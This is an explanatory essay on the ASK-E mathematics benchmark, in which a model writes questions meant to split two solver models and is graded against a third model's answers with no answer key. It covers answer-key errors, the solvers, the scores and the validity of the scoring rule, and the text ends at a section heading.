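# Grading a language model benchmark by a cross-check solver's answers instead of ground truth

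## What does an answer key do in a benchmark, and why try to do without one?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. For each question, the benchmark's makers settle on an answer they treat as correct before they test any model. Together, these answers make up the answer key. Researchers also call it the ground truth, although people, or increasingly programs, write it.

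*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematics benchmark with no answer key. The model being tested writes a question and succeeds if exactly one of two other models gives the same answer as a third model. Nobody checks whether the third model's answer is correct.

### Keys and accuracy

With a key in hand, grading is a matter of comparison. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is typical. A model may reason and run code for as long as its budget lasts, and then it submits a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key:

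accuracy = (number of answers that match the key) / (number of items)

A model that matches the key on 150 of 200 items has an accuracy of 75%.

An answer key lets graders reuse the work of solving a problem. A mathematician may need days to solve it, but only has to do so once. After that, anyone can grade any number of models on the problem without being able to solve it, and two laboratories that grade the same answers should get the same score. However, the question must have an answer short and definite enough to compare. Even then, the comparison needs some care, since a program that checks only for "5" will mark "five" wrong.

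### Why one model gives several answers

The formula above treats a model as if it had one answer to each question, but it usually has several. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities and samples from them, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model then computes scores for the next one.

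A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, and at temperature 1 the first has a probability of 75% and the second 25%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 90% and 10%, and at temperature 2 they are about 63% and 37%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time. Pratt and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for the two models that each question has to split, which would give the second token in this example about a 17% chance.

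The random draw of a single token usually hardly matters. But a solution to a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, and an early draw can decide whether the model sets up an equation or starts counting cases. Two attempts that differ in this way may end in different numbers. Sampling noise is this variation between a model's answers when it is asked the same question again.

Success on very hard problems also varies from one attempt to the next. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one open mathematics problem in two of four attempts and another in one of three. Epoch AI changed the set-up between attempts, so the variation may not come from random sampling alone.

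A natural step is therefore to ask one or more models the same question many times and count how often each answer occurs. These counts are the answer distribution. Here are two invented examples, each with ten answers.

| Question | Ten answers | Count of the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42, 42, 42, 40, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 9 |
| B | 3, 7, 12, 18, 19, 26, 31, 44, 60, 95 | 1 |

Most of the answers to question A are the same, while the answers to question B scatter over many values. The counting works the same way whether the ten answers come from one model answering ten times or ten models answering once each.

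We can fill in this table without an answer key, and need one only to calculate accuracy. For question A, accuracy is 90% if the key is 42, 10% if it is 40, and zero if it is anything else. For question B, accuracy is at most 10% whatever the key is. So if a model's answers are scattered, we know its accuracy is low even without knowing the right answer. If most of its answers agree, we need a correct key to tell whether the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

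### Errors in the key

Answer keys often contain errors, even for children's arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined fifteen older benchmarks. One word problem in SVAMP, a set of elementary exercises, says there are 14 bags of cookies, adds some other details, and then asks how many bags there are. The key gave the answer as 2. Of the 300 SVAMP items they examined, 3 had a wrong solution and another 27 had a badly written question, such as one that contradicted itself or left out essential information. After they repaired or removed these items, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the models' apparent mistakes were due to faults in the benchmark.

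Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but its record was worse. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and on June 12 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the audit began after OpenAI found more errors than anyone expected while testing its models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems, and mathematicians then checked the doubtful ones individually.

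The 42% figure covers every kind of error, not only wrong answers in the key. This matters for proposals to grade without a key, because discarding the key removes the fault only when the question is sound and the key is wrong. If the question is ambiguous or lacks a condition, the fault remains, and graders need another way to notice it. On SVAMP, bad questions outnumbered wrong solutions nine to one.

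If a share *e* of the items have wrong keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 1 − *e*, because it is marked wrong on those items. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, cites a ceiling of about 96% on ArabicMMLU, a widely used Arabic test, because of wrong keys. A model can also gain from the errors. Suppose *e* is 5% and a model has seen the wrong keys during training. If it reproduces all of them but answers only 97% of the sound items correctly, it scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05, or about 97%, which is higher than the 95% scored by a model that answers everything correctly.

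That case is deliberately extreme, and the evidence shows a milder effect on rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, audits the answer keys it relies on. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 questions, most of which the leading models disagreed on or all twelve models missed. It did not see the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked all 136 objections, and 125 stood. Removing those 125 questions raises every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changes the ranking, where two models that had been level are now narrowly separated. That rate of key errors may be tolerable for deciding which model is better, but two or three points is a large error in measuring how often a model gets medical questions wrong when scores are already in the high eighties.

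In the same audit, eight or more of the twelve models agreed on the same non-key answer for 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The reviewer upheld the objection to the key in 59 of these cases, and in 45 its own answer matched the one the models had given. Such agreement is therefore often a sign of a bad item, but not proof of one, since the key stood in the other 35 cases. The auditor and reviewer were also models, so they may share some of the twelve models' mistakes.

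Error rates also vary widely between benchmarks. The audit in *Jais 3* covered fifteen sets of Arabic test items and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), but the share removed ranged from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in another. Translated tests are especially prone to errors, because a translation can change which answer is correct while the key stays the same. Such figures are more likely to be too low than too high. To save labour, the Arabic audit checked only items that at least one strong model had got "wrong", and Vendrow and colleagues used a similar filter. This method misses any bad item on which every model agrees with the key.

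All of this can be fixed in principle, but few people go back to do it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how keys stay unchanged after release while the makers of later benchmarks copy items from earlier ones, errors included. The paper also offers a statistical indicator that finds suspect items with less effort. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the rest. Better audits are therefore a serious alternative to giving up keys, but they don't solve the other problem of getting hard questions with known answers in the first place.

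### Hard questions with known answers

A question separates two models only if one gets it right and the other does not. Pratt and colleagues point out that grade-school arithmetic no longer separates the best models, and that asking models to guess a number between one and a million doesn't separate any of them, since they will all fail regardless of skill. A benchmark needs questions between these extremes, and they have to get harder as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all of its questions have become too easy for the leading models.

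FrontierMath shows how quickly this can happen. Epoch AI built it in 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, because older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. At first, those models solved less than 2% of it. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4. According to 量子位, professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on small research projects and reduced each one to a single problem with a checkable answer. Tier 4 had 50 of these problems, and the best score at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

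The Tier 4 problems lasted fourteen months before Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 remaining problems private, and 97.6% would be 40 right answers out of 41, which leaves a better model only one more problem to gain. Astra had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

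In an Epoch AI podcast, the host noted that most benchmarks now last only months and that new ones can cost millions of dollars. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replied that pessimists were overreacting. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years, and people learn something about what models can do even from a benchmark that those models saturate on the day of its release. Burnham argued that there will be benchmarks to make as long as AI systems fail at some tasks.

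Hard questions are plentiful, especially in mathematics, but hard questions with known answers are scarce. Whoever writes the answer key must be ahead of the models, or at least willing to spend weeks on a problem that the models may soon solve in hours. Epoch AI has begun to look for alternatives to answer keys. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so there is no key, and a computer program checks the model's proof instead. Astra solved two of the problems in the official run. Checking by program works when the answer is a formal proof, but most questions don't ask for one.

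Letting a model write the key doesn't help much either. Pratt and colleagues object that such keys can be noisy or wrong, and that the model writing them must be at least as capable as the model being graded. If so, no other model could write a key for the strongest model available.

Exam papers can be informative even without an answer key. Suppose a teacher sets a question and never works out the answer. The teacher can still see from the papers that part of the class answered 42, while the rest gave a dozen different numbers.

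## How does a benchmark graded by a cross-check solver work?

In Ask-E, the model under test is the asker, and it has to ask a question that splits two other models, the boundary solvers. A third solver, the cross-check solver, gives the answer that decides whether they have split. A session is one complete exchange between an asker and a pair of boundary solvers, and it ends in one graded question.

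### A session from start to finish

A session begins with the choice of two boundary solvers from a fixed set of 20. The two usually differ in ability, and Pratt and colleagues use the gap between them as the target difficulty, so the asker should pose a question that one solver can answer and the other can't. The asker is never told which models the solvers are. Its instructions call them Model 1 and Model 2 and don't indicate which is stronger.

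Four probing rounds follow. In each one, the asker writes a practice question and both boundary solvers answer it. The asker then receives each solver's final answer and a three-to-ten-sentence summary of how the solver reached it, and uses these to choose the next question. Each boundary solver receives only the current question, with no memory of earlier rounds and no information about the purpose of the exercise.

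Every reply from the asker has three parts: reasoning about what the last answers revealed, a draft question with a worked solution, and a final copy of the question alone. Only the final copy goes to the boundary solvers, and software cuts it off after 200 words in case the asker keeps writing past the end of the question. The asker is instructed to write a question with a single unambiguous answer, such as an integer, a fraction or a short expression, and to draft another if the answer is ambiguous.

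So the asker is supposed to have the right answer to its own question, but nobody checks its solution. During the probing rounds, it also receives no feedback on which boundary solver was right, so when the two disagree, it can only judge their answers against its own solution.

After the fourth round, the asker writes its final question, which may repeat a practice question that worked. The asker never sees the result. Each boundary solver answers the final question once. The cross-check solver, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers it three times, each time from scratch and without seeing the asker's solution or the boundary solvers' answers. The session can count as a success only if all three of the cross-check solver's answers are the same, a condition known in Ask-E as consensus.

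Every model also has a token limit. The asker may write up to 6,000 tokens in a probing round and 10,000 in the final round, and the boundary solvers may write up to 4,000 and 6,000. If an asker spends all its tokens on reasoning before writing its question, it gets a reminder and one more try.

### Comparing the answers

Solvers may write the same answer as 1/2, 2/4 or "x = 1/2", so the grading has to treat equivalent forms as the same answer. Solvers must put their final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command. A program then extracts the contents of the last box in each response, or the last word if there is no box.

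The program then strips away the formatting and passes the answers to Math-Verify, an open-source library that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal. If Math-Verify finds no match, the program uses cruder tests to check whether the answers are the same text apart from spaces and capital letters, list the same solutions in a different order, or are both ways of writing "no solution". If the answers fail all these tests, a language model, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether they differ only in form. If so, they count as a match. The model is not given pairs that the program has already matched, so it cannot correct a wrong match.

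A boundary solver that runs out of tokens usually counts as wrong, since the last word of an unfinished response is rarely the answer. Pratt and colleagues accept this because, in their experience, an uncertain model tends to repeat flawed reasoning rather than commit to a wrong answer. They therefore treat running out of tokens as a strong sign that the model couldn't solve the question. That seems reasonable for most questions, though the limit also penalizes a solver that is slow but on the right track. Strictly speaking, the asker has to find a question that only one of the two solvers can finish in 6,000 tokens.

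### Five outcomes

Suppose the boundary solvers answer *a* and *b*, and the cross-check solver answers *c* all three times. The outcome depends only on how many of *a* and *b* equal *c*. Two other labels cover sessions that never reach this comparison. The answers in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Boundary solvers | Cross-check solver | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 42 and 17 | 42, 42, 42 | Exactly one boundary solver matches |
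| Too easy | 42 and 42 | 42, 42, 42 | Both match |
| Too hard | 17 and 30 | 42, 42, 42 | Neither matches |
| Bad cross-check | any | 42, 42, 17 | The cross-check answers differ |
| No question | none | none | The asker produced no usable question |

The asker's score is its calibration rate:

calibration rate = (number of calibrated sessions) / (number of sessions)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was both an asker and the cross-check solver, had 853 calibrated sessions out of 1,900, or 44.9%. The 1,900 includes sessions with a bad cross-check or no question, so these lower an asker's percentage as much as a question that was too easy does. Bad cross-checks made up no more than 1% of any asker's sessions.

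"Calibrated" here does not refer to calibrated probabilities, where events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The other labels record whether answers match, so they measure difficulty only indirectly. A badly worded question can be labeled "too hard" because each solver reads it differently, and Pratt and colleagues suspect that this happens to unclear questions quite often. The label also doesn't depend on whether the boundary solvers agree with each other. If both answer 17 and the cross-check answer is 42, the question is still "too hard".

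Either boundary solver may be the one that matches the cross-check answer, so a session is still calibrated if the weaker model matches it and the stronger one doesn't. The benchmark's makers therefore don't have to rank the solvers, which would normally require another benchmark with an answer key.

### Ministral 3B against Qwen3.5-27B

Pratt and colleagues print one session in full, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the asker. The two boundary solvers are Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ministral has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Qwen has 27 billion.

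| Round | Question | Ministral 3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | What is the remainder when 2023<sup>2023</sup> is divided by 100? | 67 | 67 |
| Probe 2 | A sequence starts 1, 2, and a<sub>n+1</sub> = (a<sub>n</sub>² + 1) / a<sub>n−1</sub>. What is the tenth term? | 4181 | 4181 |
| Probe 3 | How many strings of 8 letters from A, B and C do not contain "AB"? | 1393 | 2584 |
| Probe 4 | How many rolls of a die does it take, on average, to get two sixes in a row? | 42 | 42 |
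| Final | How many strings of 6 letters from A, B, C and D do not contain "AB"? | 2397 | 2911 |

Both solvers answered the number theory and sequence questions correctly, but Ministral 3B got the string-counting question wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 2584 in its own draft, so it sided with Qwen3.5-27B and attributed the error in its notes to a flawed method of building up the count. The dice problem revealed no further weakness. For the final question, the asker returned to strings without "AB" but changed the alphabet and the length so that Ministral 3B could not, as it wrote in its notes, "guess from memory". If this referred to the earlier round, the precaution was unnecessary, because the boundary solvers have no memory of earlier rounds.

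The right answer takes only a few lines to find. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the number of valid strings of length *n*. We can add any of the four letters to a valid string of length *n* − 1, which gives 4S<sub>n−1</sub> strings. Some of these now end in "AB" and have to go. Each of them is a valid string of length *n* − 2 followed by "AB", so there are S<sub>n−2</sub> of them:

S<sub>n</sub> = 4S<sub>n−1</sub> − S<sub>n−2</sub>

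There is one empty string and four strings of length 1. The formula then gives 15, 56, 209, 780 and 2911 for lengths 2 through 6.

The grading doesn't use this, though a reader may find it reassuring. It doesn't use the asker's draft either, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked out 2911 in two different ways before asking the question. The grading compares answers only with the cross-check solver's, which was also 2911. Qwen3.5-27B matches that answer and Ministral 3B doesn't, so the session is calibrated.

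Ministral 3B could handle the dice problem and a power with thousands of digits but not the strings, which would have been hard to predict. The asker found this out by trying. Such probing affects the score considerably, and without it Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration rate falls to 16.3%. But a single session is weak evidence of a real gap between two models, because each boundary solver answers the final question only once, and Ministral 3B might have got it right on another attempt.

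### Why two boundary solvers are needed

Requiring exactly one match from two boundary solvers prevents the asker from succeeding with trivial or impossible questions, which take no skill to write. With only one solver, an asker that needed the solver to be right could ask "What is 2 + 2?" every time, and an asker that needed it to be wrong could set a problem that no model can solve. Two solvers would both get the trivial question right and both get the impossible one wrong, so neither question would succeed.

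A little probability makes this more precise. Suppose that on a given question one boundary solver matches the cross-check answer with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, independently of each other. The chance of a calibrated session is then

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

This is zero if both probabilities are 0 or both are 1. If one solver matches 90% of the time and the other 20%, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. It reaches 100% only if one solver always matches and the other never does. If both solvers match half the time, luck alone will split them in half of the sessions, a higher rate than any asker has achieved overall. But an asker would need to know quite a lot about a pair of solvers to keep finding questions like that.

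A benchmark could also use a single solver and ask for questions at the edge of its ability. Pratt and colleagues describe several training methods like this, in which one model both asks and solves, and earns rewards for setting itself questions at the right level. This may be good for training, but the right level changes as the solver improves, so results from different months are hard to compare. Ask-E instead uses the same pairs for every asker.

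Which questions are impossible also changes over time. Besides guessing a number between one and a million, Pratt and colleagues' example of a task that all models would fail was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, three months after Ask-E's publication, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently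 written proof checker found no errors.

Guessing the number is still hopeless, but the Riemann hypothesis was beyond only the models of the time. It would never have made a good Ask-E question, because the benchmark needs short answers and a model asked whether the hypothesis is true could just reply "yes". But it shows why difficulty should not be measured on a fixed scale. In Ask-E, "too hard" means too hard for two particular models on one occasion. When stronger models arrive, Pratt and colleagues can add them to the boundary solvers by editing a configuration file, which makes the asker's task harder without anyone writing a new question.

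### 20 solvers and 190 pairs

Seventeen of the 20 boundary solvers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have between 1.5 billion and 27 billion parameters and come from seven model families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, run only on Google's servers. Many of the 20 models can reason at length before they answer. To keep the answers short, Pratt and colleagues turned this "thinking" off where they could and otherwise set it to low, so the boundary solvers are weaker than they would be at full effort.

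Twenty solvers make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each asker has ten sessions with each pair, or 1,900 sessions. These take 9,500 replies from the asker, 19,000 answers from the boundary solvers and up to 5,700 from the cross-check solver, not counting the reminders or the checks on matching answers. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers by hand.

Some models play more than one role. Gemini 3.1 Pro is both an asker and the cross-check solver, so it helps grade its own questions. Pratt and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the two roles run separately, so that the asker cannot influence the grading. The cross-check solver only has to solve questions at the boundary solvers' level, which they regard as easier than writing a question that splits those solvers. The scores barely change when Claude Opus 5 does the cross-checking. Two other askers, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, are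 also boundary solvers. Each belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, so in a tenth of its sessions it tries to separate a copy of itself from another model.

### Scores

The results cover five askers. Pratt and colleagues put an earlier version of the benchmark online in May 2026, and the table shows its scores beside the August scores. The shares of questions that were too easy or too hard come from the May version.

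| Asker | Thinking | Score, August | Score, May | Too easy, May | Too hard, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 44.9% | 45.1% | 44% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 37.4% | 37.6% | 51% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 37.2% | 37.8% | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 27.2% | 28.1% | 63% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | low | 25.2% | 25.6% | 71% | under 4% |

In May, the cross-check solver, which Pratt and colleagues then called the "answer key" model, answered each final question only once, and no language model reviewed the mismatches. The later, stricter procedure lowered every score by between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro swapped places in the ranking.

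That change of places means very little. The gap between the two in August is 0.2 points, or about four sessions out of 1,900. If we treat the sessions as independent, a score of around 40% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1900) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The true margin of error is probably a bit smaller, because every asker faces the same 190 pairs. Even so, we can't tell the two models apart, and the two-point gap between Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite could also be chance. The larger gaps are reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of the two middle models, which are well ahead of the bottom two.

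Weaker askers fail mostly by asking questions that are too easy. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 71% of its sessions in May, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no asker asked questions that were too hard in more than 12%. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have produced nothing to grade in roughly 8% of its May sessions, since its three figures add up to only about 92% and the one category left is "no question". It was the only asker running with a high level of thinking, and may well have used up its tokens. When it did ask a question, it split the pair about 41% of the time, which is closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate. Part of the difference between those two models may therefore come from the length limit rather than from skill in writing questions.

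Pratt and colleagues conclude that more capable models do better at the task. The scores fit that conclusion, but they come from only five askers, which ran at different levels of thinking. The set-up description also lists thinking levels for Claude and GPT models as askers, but the results include no models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026 and ran with little thinking, so its score of 44.9% is a poor guide to how the best models would do now.

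It is also hard to know what a good score would be, because the highest score any asker could reach is probably below 100% and nobody has estimated it. A score of 100% would require, for every one of the 190 pairs, a question that one solver always answers correctly and the other never does. For two models of similar ability there may be no such question, at least not one that fits into 200 words and has a short answer. Pratt and colleagues see substantial room for improvement because the best asker scores below 50%, but some of that room may be out of reach for any asker.

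### The hardest pairs to split

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the asker, does best when one boundary solver is small and the other is large, because the gap between them is wide and many questions of medium difficulty will fall into it. Two small solvers are harder to separate because the gap is narrower, but the questions that separate them can be fairly simple. The asker does worst with two large solvers, where the gap is narrow and the question must also be very difficult. It tends to write questions that are too easy when both solvers are large and too hard when both are small.

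Each pair has only ten sessions, so the figure for any single pair is rough. If an asker's true rate for a pair is 45%, a result of 30% or 60% would not be unusual. The pattern across many pairs is more reliable, and it is what one would expect.

An asker could ignore the pair and write questions of the same difficulty every time, some of which would fall into a gap by luck. To check for this, Pratt and colleagues had each asker write questions for an easy pair, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B, and for a hard one, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave all the questions to another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and used its failure rate to measure difficulty. It failed far more often on the questions that the strongest askers had written for the hard pair. With the weaker askers, it made little or no difference which pair the questions were for. This agrees with the scores, since an asker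 that can't write harder questions when needed will keep giving strong solvers questions that both can answer.

One of the questions that met its target in this test was to find the last three digits of 3<sup>19999</sup>. Since 3<sup>20000</sup> ends in 001, the answer is 667, the three-digit number that gives a result ending in 001 when multiplied by 3. A solver that sees this shortcut needs only a few lines, instead of a long chain of multiplications with many chances for error.

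## What does the score measure when the target is a pattern of answers?

A calibration rate measures only how many answers match. Pratt and colleagues take a high rate to mean that a model can write questions of a chosen difficulty, which they argue requires mathematical ability. But nobody knows whether the cross-check answers are right, so some of the matches might be with wrong answers. They respond to this objection in an appendix to the August version of their paper. The May version had nearly the same scoring rule but did not include this response.

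### The argument

The appendix describes two ways for a teacher to set an exam question that only part of the class can answer. The teacher can work out that the answer is A, then check that some students wrote A while the rest gave a range of answers. Or the teacher can skip the solution and check only that part of the class converged on one answer while the rest scattered. Pratt and colleagues accept that skipping the solution adds noise, but they hold that getting a class to answer in this way takes essentially the same skill. Their argument can be set out like this:

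1. The asker's target is a pattern in the answers of several models: the cross-check solver agrees with one boundary solver and disagrees with the other.
2. The cross-check answer is one part of this pattern. It is not a verdict on anything the asker wrote.
3. Producing the pattern takes essentially the skill needed to write a question of the right difficulty and solve it.
4. Therefore, the share of sessions that show the pattern measures how well a model writes such questions, even if nobody knows the answers.

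If this is right, a wrong cross-check answer does much less harm than a wrong entry in an answer key.

The scoring rule can be read in two ways. On the proxy reading, the cross-check answer is a proxy for the right answer, and a session succeeds if exactly one boundary solver solved the question. On the behavioural reading, the benchmark measures the pattern of answers itself, regardless of which answers are right.

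Pratt and colleagues defend the behavioural reading in the appendix, but much of the paper follows the proxy reading. They tell the asker to find a question that "exactly one of two models can solve correctly". They write that the cross-check solver's job is "to provide ground truth for the reward function", and they label its response as ground truth in the session they print in full. Elsewhere they say the ground truth is the boundary solvers' own performance. Some of this wording is left over from May, when they still called the third model the answer key.

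### Counting squares on a grid

An invented question shows where the readings differ. In a 5-by-5 grid of points, how many squares have all four corners on grid points?

| Model | Answer | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary solver 1 | 30 | Counted only the upright squares |
| Boundary solver 2 | 40 | Added the squares tilted by exactly 45 degrees |
| Cross-check solver | 30, 30, 30 | Counted only the upright squares |

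The right answer is 50, because ten more squares are tilted at other angles. Ask-E would label this session calibrated, since solver 1 matches the cross-check answer and solver 2 doesn't. On the proxy reading, the label should be "too hard", because neither boundary solver solved the question, and the asker has received credit it didn't earn. On the behavioural reading, the label is correct, because the asker only had to produce a certain pattern of answers and did so.

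The behavioural reading can't be wrong about a session because it only describes which answers the models gave. A split in which one model answers 30 and another 40 is of little interest in itself. We care about it because we take it as a sign that the question's difficulty lies between the two solvers' abilities, where ability means getting right answers. In this example, the solver that "failed" had noticed tilted squares that the other two models overlooked, so the split ranks the solvers in the wrong order.

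The behavioural reading therefore accurately describes the rule, but it can't by itself justify calling the score a measure of skill. That requires the cross-check solver to be right most of the time, though not in every session, and nobody has to know which sessions it got right.

### Is the cross-check answer only one part of the pattern?

The asker's score follows from the cross-check solver's judgment of the boundary solvers. The cross-check solver never judges the asker's solution.

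Suppose two of the three models answer 17 and the other answers 42. In the classroom version, it wouldn't matter who wrote which answer. In Ask-E, the session is labelled calibrated if the 42 comes from a boundary solver and "too hard" if it comes from the cross-check solver. Labelling the same answers differently makes sense only if we have a special reason to trust one model's answer. Pratt and colleagues also say that the cross-check solver should be at least as capable as the boundary solvers, which would be hard to explain if its answer were just one more piece of behaviour.

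When the two boundary solvers disagree, either one of them is right or both are wrong in different ways. The cross-check solver is meant to distinguish these cases, which it can do only if its answers are usually correct. A rule that made no use of truth could drop the cross-check solver and count every session in which the boundary solvers disagree.

A session also records barely enough answers to call them a distribution. The classroom argument relies on many students, so that a cluster of equal answers stands out from the different ones. An Ask-E session ends with five answers, three of which come from the same model. With so few, "part of the class converged" and "the rest scattered" describe one match between two models and one mismatch.

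When Claude Opus 5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the cross-check solver, no asker's score moved by more than 0.6 percentage points, and Pratt and colleagues conclude that the scores don't depend on the grading model. But if the cross-check answer were merely part of a pattern of behaviour, there would be no particular reason to expect a model from another company to give the same answers. The simplest explanation is that both models usually find the right answer to questions at this level. The result makes the scores more credible, but it does so by supporting the proxy reading. It isn't conclusive, since label changes in individual sessions could have cancelled out, or the two models could share some errors.

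### Does writing a good question take the skill of solving it?

Pratt and colleagues claim in the main text of their paper that writing a question that separates two models takes all the skills needed to answer it, and more. This is a stronger claim than the one in their appendix. If it is right, a poor solver could not write such questions well, though a good solver might also fail to. Two contests in which models write problems for each other give some evidence on this.

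*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt the other models' problems. A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, estimated from how other models did on them. The rank correlation between the author and solver ratings is about 0.6, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. Grok 4.20 was seventh as a solver and last as an author, which is consistent with the claim. Gemini 3 Flash, on a low thinking setting, was last as a solver but eighth as an author, which is harder to reconcile with it. This second result comes from one model's 30 problems, and the contest rewards authors for the hardest valid problems they can write, whereas Ask-E rewards questions that fall between two solvers. Even so, writing and solving problems don't seem as tightly linked as the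 claim implies.

The link was closer in *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), a contest among 18 models. Each puzzle is a short program, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return "true". Success at writing puzzles and at solving them had a rank correlation of 0.81. Writing was much harder than solving. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received but won only 1.8% of its rounds as an author.

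However, 28.2% of the puzzles came with a wrong solution from their own author. In that contest, the author loses the round at once. Ask-E has no such check, so a question that the asker can't solve still goes to the boundary solvers and may well split them. An asker can therefore produce the target pattern without solving its own question. Each session includes the asker's draft solutions, so it should be possible to count how often this happens, at least as judged by the cross-check answers.

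Writing a puzzle can also be easier than solving it, even when the author knows the answer. In one puzzle that Henniger and Poesia print, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code. The number to find was 2<sup>127</sup> − 1, a known prime. An author can build such a puzzle with one multiplication, while the solver has to factor the product. Grok 4.20 failed to solve this one. Ask-E limits this advantage because the session succeeds only if the cross-check solver and one boundary solver reach the same answer, and the boundary solver has only 6,000 tokens.

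An asker also has to judge what other models will find difficult, which may be a separate skill. Two studies of how well models predict what students find hard suggest that it is. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, asked models to play students of different levels and compared the results with how hard American pupils had found the same test items. Gemma models predicted the real difficulty better than Llama and Qwen models that were stronger at mathematics. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models struggle to set aside what they know when they imitate a weak student, and that larger models are not reliably better at judging difficulty. Both studies are about human students, and Ask-E's probing rounds reduce how much the asker has to guess. But strong models could still have trouble predicting where weaker models will make mistakes,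 as a strong mathematician may with a weak one.

The best evidence for the claim comes from a training experiment. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 steps to ask questions that split pairs of small models, without rewarding it for its own correct answers. Its average accuracy on 550 competition problems rose by 1.1 percentage points, with gains of 0.7 to 1.4 points in three separate runs. We would expect this if asking and answering share some skills. But the gain is small, and the only comparison is with the untrained model. The model also got a lot of practice at solving, since it worked through a solution to each question it drafted.

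A calibration rate therefore mixes two overlapping but distinct skills, mathematical ability and the ability to judge other models from their replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, recommends measuring such components separately. For Ask-E, this could mean reporting both how often each asker's own solution agrees with the cross-check answer and how often its questions split the pair.

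### A score relative to 20 solvers

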